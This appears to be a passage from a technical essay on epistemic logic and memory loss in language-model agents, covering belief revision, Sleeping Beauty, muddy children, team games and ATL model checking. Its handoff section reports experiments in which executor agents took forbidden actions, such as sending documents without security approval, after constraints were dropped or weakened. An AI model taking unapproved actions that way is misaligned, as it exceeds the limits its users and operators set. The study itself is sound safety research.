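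The agent also still knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and every statement that is true at all points of the system. Logicians call this logical omniscience. For example, an agent whose context contains the product of two enormous primes knows both primes, because they are the same in every run that contains that product, even if the agent cannot compute them.

Under the omniscience assumption, the inbox agent still "knows" after compaction that a user wrote to it at time 1, that it then read a list of emails, and that its harness compacted the context at time 3. These events happen in both runs, so no loss of memory can remove this knowledge. But the context mentions none of them, and a language model that reads only "task: clean the inbox" may never consider that an earlier message set limits.

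None of this makes the definition wrong, and Fagin and colleagues find it useful to ascribe knowledge "even to wires", which do no reasoning. But predicting behaviour requires a narrower definition. Their book covers several alternatives, including one that counts a statement as known only if the agent is also aware of it, and another that allows "impossible worlds" in which the laws of logic fail.

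Algorithmic knowledge is probably the alternative that suits language models best. Under this definition, an agent knows only what its own algorithm can work out from its local state. An engineer can estimate what a model knows by giving it the compacted context and asking whether the user requested confirmation. The model may answer correctly and still fail to use the information while deleting emails, so the estimate should be treated with some caution.

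### False summaries require a notion of belief

If a false summary, such as "delete promotional and spam emails", occurs only in run A, the agent absurdly counts as "knowing" that the user asked for confirmation. The modeller can fix this by adding a run C, in which the user did order these deletions. The contexts at (A, 3) and (C, 3) are then the same, so the agent no longer knows whether the user asked for confirmation.

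This still describes the agent poorly. A model that reads a clear order to delete emails probably has no doubt about what the user wants. It has a false belief, which the operator K cannot represent because an agent can know only what is true.

A belief operator can represent false beliefs. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which Bφ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every point in R(w), the set of points compatible with the agent's beliefs at w. Knowledge is defined in the same form, but for belief, R(w) need not contain w. For the inbox agent, let R(w) contain the points that have the same context as w and an accurate summary. Then R(A, 3) contains only (C, 3), so the agent falsely believes at (A, 3) that the user did not ask for confirmation, and the truth principle fails. Both introspection principles still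 hold because R(w) depends only on the context, and the agent's beliefs are consistent as long as R(w) is not empty.

Corrections cause a further difficulty. In Belardinelli and Zhang's example, Alice believes that she locked her office door, and Bob tells her that it was open. Standard dynamic epistemic logic models an announcement by deleting the possibilities that contradict it. Alice considered only possibilities in which the door was locked, so she is left with none. She then believes every statement, including that the door was both open and not open. The inbox agent would also believe every statement if its user wrote "I told you to wait".

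The usual repair ranks possibilities by plausibility. Alice then believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones, and Bob's remark changes the ranking. Belardinelli and Zhang find that this approach cannot represent people who are mistaken about their own beliefs, such as an employer who claims to believe in gender equality but consistently favours one gender in hiring. They also find that it cannot represent the effect of a hedged remark. If Bob says only that the door *might* be open, Alice should suspend judgement without adopting any new belief about the door. In their own logic, if Alice believed that the door was not open, the remark adds possibilities in which it is. Otherwise, it changes nothing. An agent should treat a user's message "I may have asked you to check with me first" in the same way.

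### Conditioning and reflection

Many decisions depend on degrees of belief, and the standard way to revise these is conditioning. The agent drops the runs that new information rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Conditioning is closely tied to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle. In its general form, an agent's present probability for an event should lie between the lowest and highest probabilities it may assign to that event at a given later time. If every probability you could give the event tomorrow is above 60%, you should not give it 50% today.

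Conditioning and reflection both hold in synchronous systems with perfect recall. Halpern's *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* shows how forgetting breaks them. An agent that always knows the time sees a coin land heads and later forgets the result. Its probability for heads falls from 1 to 1/2, and conditioning on new information could not produce that change. Reflection fails too, because the agent can foresee that its probability will be 1/2 and still rightly keeps it at 1. Similarly, if half of all users ask for confirmation, the inbox agent's probability that its own user did so falls from 1 to 1/2 when the harness compacts its context and the request is lost. The agent knows more before compaction, so it should not defer to its later opinion.

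### Sleeping Beauty

Losing track of time is a separate problem, and its best-known example is the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The puzzle is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

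Halpern's simplest model has one run for heads and one for tails, each with probability 1/2. Beauty's information set contains three points, and two rules assign probabilities to them. The rule that Halpern proposed with Mark Tuttle divides each run's probability among that run's points. The rule that Halpern derives from the philosopher Adam Elga gives each point the full probability of its run, then rescales the three numbers to add up to 1.

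| Rule | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Tuttle | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Halpern and Tuttle's rule fixes only the total of 1/2 for tails, which the table divides equally. The rules agree whenever every run the agent considers possible has the same number of points in the information set. They therefore always agree in synchronous systems, where that number is one.

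The case for 1/2 is that the coin is fair and Beauty learns nothing by waking, since she knew she would wake whatever happened. The case for 1/3 is that if the researchers repeat the experiment many times, about a third of the awakenings follow heads. Elga also argues that if Beauty learned it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely. Given tails, Monday and Tuesday also seem equally likely, so each of the three awakenings has probability 1/3.

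Halpern agrees that Sleeping Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 if she learns that it is Monday, but points out that she does not learn this. In a variant where the researchers sometimes tell her the day, Halpern and Tuttle's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 when they tell her that it is Monday. When they do not tell her the day, the rule gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the supposition that it is Monday. Learning a fact and supposing it can therefore lead to different probabilities.

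Each answer has awkward consequences. Suppose heads has probability 0.99, and tails leads to 9,900 awakenings. By Elga's rule, Beauty goes to sleep almost certain of heads and wakes up almost certain of tails, although she always knew that she would wake. If she instead answers 1/2 for a fair coin, she must give heads probability 2/3 on the supposition that it is Monday, even if the researchers toss the coin only after the Monday awakening.

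Bets don't settle the matter either. If Beauty wins $1 for each correct guess at each awakening, she should always guess tails, which earns $1 on average against 50 cents for heads. If she can win only once per experiment, both guesses are equally good. A bookmaker can also exploit either answer, with a set of bets that each look fair when she accepts them:

| Her answer | Bet before the experiment | Bet on waking | Result if heads | Result if tails |
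|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | pay $15 to win $30 on tails | pay $10 to win $20 on heads, at every awakening | −15 + 10 = −$5 | 15 − 20 = −$5 |
| 1/3 | pay $15 to win $30 on heads | pay $20 to win $30 on tails, settled once per experiment | 15 − 20 = −$5 | −15 + 10 = −$5 |

Halpern prefers the answer 1/2 mainly because Halpern and Tuttle's rule preserves conditioning and reflection in every system with perfect recall, synchronous or not. Under Elga's rule, Beauty's probability for heads is sure to fall from 1/2 to 1/3, which violates reflection. A defender of 1/3 can answer that reflection is not a reasonable requirement for someone who loses track of time. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius argued that the principle fails in several such cases.

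Whether the theorem applies to Beauty also depends on whether the model includes the time she spends asleep. She has perfect recall in Halpern's simplest model only because it leaves that time out. If the model includes her sleeping states, she can reach the same waking state by two different sequences of states, so she lacks perfect recall. The theorem then no longer applies, although Halpern and Tuttle's rule still gives 1/2.

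Something similar can happen when an agent's summary repeats within a run. Suppose the inbox agent's context is "task: clean the inbox" once in run A and twice in run B, the runs are equally likely, and the user asked for confirmation only in run A. Then the user asked for confirmation in half of all tasks, but only a third of the model calls that start from this context belong to those tasks. A developer who measures errors should therefore decide whether to count tasks or calls before choosing a probability.

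Uncertainty about time matters even when the two rules agree. In an example that Halpern discusses, a prisoner with perfect recall has two clocks, one an hour ahead of the other, and each is equally likely to be right. A fair coin decides whether the lights go out at midnight, which they do on heads. Consider what the prisoner believes when the true time is 11:30 and the light is on:

- If the slow clock is right, the clocks show 11:30 and 12:30. The prisoner can rule out only the case in which the fast clock is right and the coin landed heads. Of the three equally likely cases left, one has heads, so heads gets 1/3.
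- If the fast clock is right, the clocks show 10:30 and 11:30. Midnight has not passed on either clock, so heads keeps its probability of 1/2.

The average of these two opinions is 5/12, below the prisoner's initial 1/2. Reflection still holds because 1/2 is within the range of the two opinions, at its upper end. In a synchronous system with perfect recall, an agent's present opinion always equals the average of its possible later opinions, weighted by their probabilities. This equality can fail for an agent that doesn't know the time, even if it has a complete record of its past.

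### Logics with a forgetting operator

In the runs model, an agent forgets when its local state stops distinguishing two runs; there is no separate forgetting operation. Other logics treat forgetting as an action, so a formula can express "after the agent forgets p, φ is true". *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014) traces this approach to 2006 work by Baral and Zhang, in which an agent that forgets φ knows neither φ nor its negation. In *Introspective forgetting*, by van Ditmarsch, Herzig and colleagues, the agent is also aware of its new ignorance, and its beliefs that do not involve the forgotten fact remain true.

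Forgetting a compound statement is harder to define than forgetting a simple one. In *Forgetting complex propositions*, Fernández–Duque, Nepomuceno–Fernández and colleagues (2015) distinguish forgetting π from forgetting whether π. An agent that forgets π no longer knows that π is true, but if it knew that π was false, it may still know that. An agent that forgets whether π no longer knows if π is true or false. Their model keeps the possibilities the agent already had and adds altered copies of them, some with π false and some with π true.

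Let p be "the user wants confirmation", let q be "the user wants to keep receipts", and suppose the agent knows both. To make it forget whether p ∧ q, the model can add copies in which p is false or copies in which q is false. In the first case, q is still true in every possibility, so the agent still knows q, and in the second it still knows p for the same reason. The operator covers every minimal way of forgetting, so one can prove that the agent still knows p or still knows q, but not which. Compaction need not be minimal, so a bad summary can lose both instructions.

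In a different tradition, forgetting means removing a variable from a body of information while keeping every consequence that does not mention it. In propositional logic, forgetting p in a formula produces the disjunction of two versions of the formula, one with p set to true and one with p set to false. Forgetting p in "p, and if p then q" leaves q. *Uniform Interpolation in Distributed Knowledge Modal Logics* (2026) proves that in S5 and several related logics, the result of forgetting a variable can always be expressed in the same logic, even with an operator for what a group would know by pooling its information. This gives a standard for a summary that must leave out a topic, such as a customer's medical history, but should keep everything else that follows from the original information.

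Liang and Wáng (2025), in *Epistemic Skills*, treat forgetting, or "oblivion", as the loss of skills. A skill is anything that helps an agent tell possibilities apart, including access to a set of records. For each pair of worlds, the model lists the skills that fail to distinguish them. The agent knows φ if φ is true in every world that none of its skills can distinguish from the actual one. In their example, the worlds are planets, and Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn count as beautiful. An agent that can judge a planet's size and whether it has a moon knows that Earth is beautiful, because the only other small planet with a moon is Mars. The agent loses this knowledge if it loses either skill, because it then confuses Earth with planets that are not beautiful (Mercury and Venus without the moon skill, Uranus and Neptune without the size skill).

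Liang and Wáng call a statement forgettable if the agent would not know it after losing some set of skills. An agent with no skills cannot tell any worlds apart, so every factual statement that is false in at least one world is forgettable. Asking which losses matter is more useful. If the inbox agent's skills are access to the user's message and access to the list of emails, it forgets that the user asked for confirmation if it loses access to the message, but not if it loses access to the list.

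In Liang and Wáng's model, an agent that loses a skill also loses everything it knew through that skill. *Reasoning about Changes of Observational Power in Logics of Knowledge and Time*, by Barrière, Maubert and colleagues, makes the opposite assumption, that an agent remembers what it saw before it lost a way of observing. If an agent loses its connection to a calendar, their logic fits as long as the earlier calendar results are still in the agent's context. Once the harness has cleared those results, Liang and Wáng's model fits better.

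## Reasoning about groups in which some agents forget

Agents that work together need to know something about what the others know. For example, an agent that delegates a task may rely on its partner still knowing the user's instructions. If the partner's harness has since compacted its context, the delegating agent can be wrong about this even though it has forgotten nothing itself.

### Nested and common knowledge

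Nested knowledge is knowledge about knowledge. For example, K_a K_b φ means that agent a knows that agent b knows φ. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define several kinds of knowledge for a group G:

- **Distributed knowledge, D_G φ:** someone who knew everything that each member knows would know φ.
- **Everyone knows, E_G φ:** each member knows φ.
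- **Nested to depth k, E_G^k φ:** everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on, that φ is true, with "everyone knows" occurring k times.
- **Common knowledge, C_G φ:** E_G^k φ is true for every k ≥ 1.

Common knowledge involves infinitely many conditions, but it can be checked more simply by following steps between points. Each step goes from one point to another that some member of the group cannot distinguish from it. E_G^k φ is true if φ is true at every point reachable from the actual point in k steps, and C_G φ is true if φ is true at every point reachable in any number of steps. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues define common knowledge by reachability in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*.

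Halpern and Moses point out that the four kinds of group knowledge coincide if all the agents' knowledge comes from one shared memory. Language-model agents with separate contexts don't meet this condition, even if they can all open the same file, because an agent may not have read it.

A fact can become common knowledge only if all the agents' knowledge changes at the same moment. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of Alice sending Bob a message that always arrives within a time ε but does not include the time she sent it. After ε, Alice knows that Bob knows she sent it. Each further layer of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another ε, so they never reach common knowledge, even if ε is a nanosecond. If they share a clock and the message includes its sending time m, they have common knowledge at time m + ε.

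An instruction φ can be common knowledge only while every agent can rule out that another has already lost it. Suppose a planner and an executor have both read φ, and the executor's harness then drops it during compaction, while the planner's local state does not change. If φ had been common knowledge before the compaction, the planner would have known that it was, and would still know this afterwards because its local state is the same. But an agent can know only what is true, and φ is no longer common knowledge once the executor has lost it. So φ was not common knowledge even before the compaction.

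### Three muddy children

The muddy children puzzle shows how much a conclusion can depend on what other agents remember. Some children in a group have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether any of them can prove that she is muddy. The children reason perfectly, tell the truth and answer simultaneously.

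Let the children be a, b and c, and let 101 be the world in which a and c are muddy and b is clean. At first, each child cannot distinguish two worlds that differ only in her own digit. Suppose the actual world is 111, and let **m** be "at least one child is muddy".

Every child knows **m** before the father speaks, because she sees two muddy foreheads. But child a considers 011 possible, in 011 child b would consider 001 possible, and in 001 child c would consider 000 possible, where **m** is false. Since 000 is three steps away, E²**m** is true but E³**m** is not. The father's public statement removes 000 and makes **m** common knowledge. Telling each child privately, without the others noticing, would not have helped.

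| Event | Worlds left | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The father's statement | all except 000 | at least one child is muddy |
| Round 1: all answer "no" | 110, 101, 011, 111 | a child who was the only muddy one would see no mud and answer "yes" |
| Round 2: all answer "no" | 111 | in 110, a would see mud only on b, and b's "no" in round 1 would tell her that she was muddy too; the other cases are similar |
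| Round 3: all answer "yes" | 111 | each child knows that all three are muddy |

Belardinelli and colleagues treat two histories as indistinguishable to a child if they have the same length (synchrony) and look the same to her at every step (perfect recall). The solution uses these assumptions at different places:

- **Round 1** needs little memory. A child only has to remember the father's statement.
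- **Round 2** uses perfect recall. In 110, a can answer "yes" only if she remembers that b answered "no" in round 1.
- **Round 3** uses synchrony as well. Three answers of "no" in round 1 rule out the worlds with one muddy child, and in round 2 they rule out those with two. A child who has lost count cannot tell which worlds the answers exclude.

Each child also needs to know that the others meet these conditions. In round 3, a rules out 011 because b would have answered "yes" in round 2 if 011 were the true state, but b could have done so only by remembering c's first answer.

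Presentations of the muddy children puzzle often leave assumptions about memory implicit. *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (2023) lists perfect reasoning, full attention and truthfulness among the children's common knowledge, along with "much more". *Dynamic Logic of Common Knowledge in a Proof Assistant* (2007), which formalises the puzzle so that a computer can check it, has to state that the muddy children remember what they first saw.

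### How much memory the puzzle needs

The puzzle requires less than perfect recall. The table shows how c's memory affects when she first answers "yes" if she is muddy. She always sees the other two foreheads. The other children remember everything and know what kind of memory c has.

| What c remembers | Only c is muddy | c and one other are muddy | All three are muddy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | round 1 | round 2 | round 3 |
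| The father's statement, the last answers and the round number | round 1 | round 2 | round 3 |
| The father's statement and the last answers | round 1 | round 2 | never |
| The father's statement only | round 1 | never | never |
| Nothing | never | never | never |

The last answers and a round number are enough because three answers of "no" in round 2 show that at least three children are muddy, whatever happened in round 1. Without the round number, c never finds out that she is muddy when all three are. After hearing three answers of "no", she can't tell whether it is round 3 and she is muddy or round 2 and she is clean. The other two then answer "yes", but this doesn't help her, because they would have done the same one round earlier if she were clean. A step counter in an agent's context could make a similar difference while taking up much less space than a complete record.

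### When the others do not know that a child forgets

Suppose c remembers only the father's statement, while a and b assume that she remembers everything. If all the answers in round 1 were "no", a second "no" from a child who remembers them shows that she sees two muddy foreheads, but a second "no" from c shows only that she sees at least one.

Suppose the actual world is 101, where children a and c are muddy and b is clean. All three answer "no" in round 1. In round 2, child a correctly answers "yes", but c answers "no" because she has forgotten a's first answer. Child b sees mud on both of them. She expects two answers of "yes" if she is clean and two of "no" if she is muddy, so one of each fits no world she considers possible. If she could hear only c, she would wrongly conclude that she was muddy.

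Other inferences are still valid. In 101, a relies only on c's answer in round 1, which c could give without remembering any earlier answers. In 111, a and b still answer "yes" correctly in round 3, because each can rely on the other's "no" in round 2.

The result is worse if c also forgets the father's statement before the first question. Suppose she is the only muddy child. She sees no mud and should answer "yes", but she answers "no". Both a and b see mud only on c, who apparently cannot tell that she is muddy, so each concludes that she herself must be muddy too. In round 2 they both wrongly answer "yes". They have forgotten nothing and their reasoning is valid, but they assume that c remembers the father's statement.

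If a and b know about c's memory, they avoid these errors. When c forgets only the answers, a and b answer "yes" in the same round as in the standard puzzle, in every world. When c is muddy and has also forgotten the father's statement, a and b can never find out whether they are muddy. Both see mud on c, so they could have learned this only from her reaction to the statement.

A modeller can easily miss the difference between these cases. If c has the same kind of memory in every run of a system, a and b automatically take it into account. *Diversity of Logical Agents in Games* (van Benthem and Liu, 2004) notes that in the usual game models, every agent's type of memory is common knowledge. To make b uncertain about c's memory, the modeller has to include runs in which c remembers and runs in which she does not. To make b confidently wrong, the modeller also needs a belief operator, as with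 false summaries.

Another problem is that standard logics of public announcements delete worlds permanently. Liu (2007) shows in *Diversity of Agents and their Interaction* that this gives agents perfect recall. If an agent hears q and then p, these logics imply that it still knows q, which is false of an agent that remembers only the last announcement. One of the repairs Liu describes keeps copies of the deleted worlds so that they can be restored when an agent forgets.

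An agent can sometimes discover that its partner forgets. In 101, if b considers it possible that c has a poor memory, she can infer from the mixed answers both that she is clean and that c has forgotten round 1. But van Benthem and Liu point out that no finite number of observations can distinguish a partner with perfect recall from one with a sufficiently large finite memory.

A planner therefore learns little when an executor raises no objection to a request. The executor may have checked the request against the user's instruction, or it may no longer have the instruction. The planner can avoid relying on the executor's memory by repeating the instruction with each request.

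### A team as one forgetful player

Game theorists often study a related problem, in which every member of a team remembers perfectly but the members, like bridge partners, cannot tell each other what they see. In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merge the members into a single player, the coordinator, who has all their information sets and receives their total payoff. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do the same and call the merged player a "meta-player".

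The coordinator, like many copies of a program modelled as one agent, has imperfect recall even though no member does, because it "forgets" the first bridge partner's cards when the move passes to the second. Conversely, a modeller can turn a forgetful player into a team by giving each information set to a different person. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2022) add in *Team Belief DAG* that a team whose members can communicate privately during play amounts to one player with perfect recall.

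A small game from Carminati and colleagues illustrates the device. Chance picks a bit, 0 or 1, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 publicly announces a bit. Then player 2, a teammate, and player 3, an opponent, both guess the original bit. The team scores 1 if player 2 is right and player 3 is wrong, and −1 otherwise.

If the teammates randomise independently, they cannot inform player 2 without also informing player 3, and the best they can guarantee is −1/2 on average. They do better if they toss a coin together before the game. On heads, player 1 announces the true bit and player 2 repeats it. On tails, player 1 announces the opposite bit and player 2 reverses it. Player 2 is then always right, while player 3 can only guess, so the average rises to 0. For the coordinator, the shared coin toss corresponds to randomising once over complete plans, and independent randomisation corresponds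 to randomising separately at each information set. The two methods are equivalent under perfect recall.

Treating two teammates as one player also lets a model represent joint changes of plan. Each teammate may have no reason to change strategy alone, even though both would gain by changing together.

Private information is harder to deal with than hidden actions. According to *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (2022), a modeller can safely treat a teammate's hidden action as visible to the whole team, but treating her private information this way would give the team knowledge it does not have. Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, compared teams that can communicate throughout, only before play, or never. They found that the loss from limited communication can become arbitrarily large as the game tree grows.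 (Finding a team's best strategy is a separate and difficult computational problem.)

A long session broken up by compactions can be modelled as such a team, with each summary as a move that the next member sees. But Carminati and colleagues assume that players always know how many moves have been made, which rules out absentmindedness, so an agent that can see the same summary twice needs a step number or a different model. The members must also share the same goal. And because the merged model removes the boundaries between members, it cannot represent one member's mistake about what another remembers.

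### Passing on a constraint

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a constraint identified by one language-model agent survives a handoff to another. The tasks were invented business requests, such as sending a document outside the company before the security team had approved it. A reviewer with the full context identified the missing approval, a second model call wrote a handoff, and an executor chose an action without seeing the full policy. The main experiment had 1,296 episodes and six model configurations. The reviewer was right every time and the permissions never changed, so the experiment isolates the effect of the handoff.

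Sun and colleagues counted a constraint as deactivated if the handoff dropped it or weakened it, for example by calling the approval a formality. They compared several ways of writing the handoff:

| Handoff | Constraint deactivated | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint passed on directly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Compression that keeps the constraint's structure | 27.8% | 0.0% |
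| Past approval treated as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Approval left for a later agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compression over several simulated handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |

In the last two rows, the most damaged text did not lead to the most forbidden actions. The executor may be more likely to proceed when the text leaves approval to somebody else than when it has only lost details.

In a further test, Sun and colleagues gave each of 64 handoffs to two executors. Without repair, the executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of cases. Restoring the full constraint (the order to stop, the missing condition, who can resolve it and what to do instead) reduced this to 0.0%. Telling the executor to check for visible authorisation reduced it to 1.6%, but did not change the handoff text, in which the constraint remained deactivated in 95.3% of cases. A team could therefore pass a test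 of its final action and still hand a defective record to the next agent.

As with false summaries, the formal definition of knowledge can fail to capture this kind of damage. If an executor reads that the missing approval is a formality, it may still count as "knowing" that approval is missing, even though the text gives it a reason to go ahead.

Sun and colleagues deliberately produced the different kinds of weakening and told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and its caveats as non-blocking, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary handoffs fail. They also generated some of the multi-stage handoffs in a single model call. It is still unknown how often agents weaken constraints in this way when nobody prompts them to, or whether an executor that could question the reviewer would recover what was lost.

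### Passing on what an agent has learned

An agent may also need to pass on something it had to work out for itself. Yibo Liu (2026) studied this in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small text-based worlds. Each world has hidden rules, and an attempt, or "life", scores from 0 to 5. The layout changes between lives, so only knowledge of the rules is worth passing on. A world's rules all fit into a 300-character note. With such a note from the designer, each of the six models averaged at least 4.61, while with no information none averaged more than 2.21.

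The main experiment compared one agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain received only a 300-character note from the one before. All six models did worse in the chain, by 0.26 to 0.67 points on average over the last four lives. This loss was 19% to 48% of what the single agent had gained from its history. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent in its fourth life.

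Liu then separated three possible causes. In one variant, each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives, which isolates the effect of changing the agent. In another, each agent played from a 300-character note, but the writer of the note could read the complete record. Comparing this with the complete record gives the cost of compressing once, and comparing it with the ordinary chain gives the cost of repeatedly summarising summaries. The table shows the points lost to each cause, in the ten worlds where each model's total loss was greatest:

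| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Replacing the agent did little or no harm if its successor received the full record, even though the record left out the earlier agents' reasoning. For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from repeated compression. The figures for these worlds probably overstate this effect somewhat, because Liu chose the worlds for their large losses. Over all 56 worlds, letting the writer read the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol lost.

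The notes suggest why. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note kept it almost 90% of the time for the two strongest models. When a rule was missing, the next note supplied it only about 15% of the time. Some rules can be worked out only from the evidence of several lives together, much as a group can have distributed knowledge that no member has. But an agent that does not yet see why an observation matters will probably leave it out of its note, and its successor cannot recover it. In worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two lives, the chain lost almost nothing.

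Asking GPT-6.1 Sol for a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open ideas instead of an ordinary note did not improve its score in the difficult worlds (1.57, compared with 1.65). The score rose to 3.83 when the note could be 1,500 characters long, and to 3.47 when the note was limited to 300 characters but its writer could read the full record. These results support keeping the raw record and writing each new summary from it, at least while the work is unfinished.

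Liu does not claim that losses of this size would occur in real work. The worlds are small and artificial, the models come from two providers, and each life starts afresh. In many real tasks, part of the earlier work survives outside the note. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studies such a case, in which one model takes over a coding task from another and inherits all its file edits.

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Liu measured what the writer of a handoff believes about its reader. A writer that wrongly assumes its successor has seen the full policy, or remembers an earlier life, could leave out information the successor needs. An experiment could test this by keeping the successor's memory fixed and varying only what the writer is told about it.

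## Verifying what a forgetful agent can achieve

Handoff experiments measure what particular agents do with the information they receive. A designer may also want to know what any agent in the same position could do, such as whether an executor that never sees the user's instruction could still be sure of obeying it. If no executor could, a better language model will not help, and the designer has to change the harness.

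Model checking can answer such questions. It uses an algorithm to decide whether a formula is true in a finite model, and it covers every possible run, whereas testing covers only the runs that somebody tries.

### A language for abilities

The usual language for describing abilities is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ means that the agents in group A have strategies that make γ true whatever everyone else does, where γ describes the future using ○ (at the next step), □ (now and always), U (until) and ◇ (now or later). For example, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩◇tidy means that the agent can ensure the inbox is eventually tidy. In ATL, each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ applies to a single temporal operator. The extension ATL* also allows combinations such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(◇φ ∧ ◇ψ).

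A formula can also describe one agent's power over another's abilities. *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, by Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, gives the example of a voter who can always prevent coercion. The formula is ⟨⟨voter⟩⟩□¬⟨⟨coercer⟩⟩γ, where γ means that the coercer punishes her if and only if she did not vote for his candidate.

Whether such formulas are true depends on what a strategy can take into account. Arias, Jamroga and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic*, set out the four standard variants, in which capital letters stand for perfect information (I) and perfect recall (R):

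| | No recall: the strategy uses | Perfect recall: the strategy uses |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | the current global state (Ir) | all global states so far (IR) |
| Imperfect information | the current observation (ir) | all observations so far (iR) |

With imperfect information, a strategy must be uniform, meaning it chooses the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrates the need for this rule with a guard who sets the code of a vault to 0 or 1 and a robber who does not know the code and gets one try. In an early combination of ATL with epistemic logic, the robber counted as able to open the vault, because the strategy "enter 0 if the code is 0, and 1 if it is 1" was allowed even though the robber cannot follow it.

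### A doctor who has to remember

In another of Jamroga's examples, a patient's symptoms fit two diseases that need different treatments. The doctor can treat the patient immediately or order a blood test. The result appears at the next step, and after that the doctor again sees only the symptoms. Suppose she can treat the patient only once.

With perfect recall, the doctor can ensure that the patient recovers by ordering the test, remembering the result and giving the matching treatment. Without recall she cannot, because the situations before and after the test look the same to her, so her strategy must choose the same action in both. If that action is the test, she repeats it forever, and if it is a treatment, it may be the wrong one.

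The example also shows two meanings of "can". If the patient has the first disease, the first treatment will cure him, so the doctor has the *objective* ability to cure him in one step. She lacks the *subjective* ability, which requires a single strategy that works in every state she cannot distinguish from the actual one. Objective ability is relevant to a designer who knows the starting state and writes the program, while subjective ability is relevant to an agent that has to find the strategy by itself.

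The doctor without recall can still adopt a new strategy while the test result is on the screen, such as "give the first treatment whenever I see these symptoms". This strategy uses only her current observation, and it cures the patient. So ⟨⟨doctor⟩⟩○⟨⟨doctor⟩⟩◇cured is true although ⟨⟨doctor⟩⟩◇cured is false. The new strategy preserves the test result, much as a plan kept in the inbox agent's summary can preserve a dropped instruction.

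With perfect recall, the implication from ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ to ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ is valid, meaning that it is true in every state of every model. Jamroga compares the valid formulas of the four variants. Under imperfect information, every ATL formula valid for agents without recall is also valid for agents with recall, and every formula valid for agents with recall is also valid under perfect information. The converses fail, so there are fewer valid formulas to use in proofs about forgetful agents.

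Under perfect information, memory doesn't affect whether an ATL formula is true, but it can affect whether an ATL* formula is. Suppose a robot in a corridor has to visit the room at each end. Without memory, it goes in the same direction every time it is in the middle of the corridor, so it can reach either room but not both.

### What checking costs

For agents with perfect information, an algorithm can check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ by working backwards. It marks the states where φ is true, then those from which A can force a move into a marked state, and continues until it finds no more. Checking any ATL formula takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model times the number of subformulas.

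Working backwards relies on the law that ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ is equivalent to φ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇φ. The law fails for the forgetful doctor, so this method would wrongly show that she can cure the patient. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the usual method for agents without recall, which is to guess a whole uniform strategy, remove the transitions the strategy never uses, and check that every remaining path meets the goal. The guess takes the most computation because the number of strategies can grow exponentially with the number of states.

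Jamroga gives these costs for models that list every state and transition:

| Variant | ATL | ATL* |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, no recall | P | PSPACE |
| Perfect information, perfect recall | P | 2EXPTIME |
| Imperfect information, no recall | Δ₂ᴾ | PSPACE |
| Imperfect information, perfect recall | undecidable | undecidable |

A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. It is in PSPACE if the memory needed grows at most polynomially, and in 2EXPTIME if the time grows at most doubly exponentially. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that can be solved in polynomial time with an imaginary device that instantly answers questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

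Undecidability arises even in small settings. Belardinelli and colleagues cite a proof that needs only three agents and the formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩□p. In Jamroga's sketch of the proof, the model's runs simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. Agents 1 and 2, each with only a partial view, have to update the tape to the left and right of the machine's head. They can keep p true forever exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine halts. The result depends on unlimited memory. Teams with finite contexts in a finite environment have finitely many states, so the problem is decidable for them in principle.

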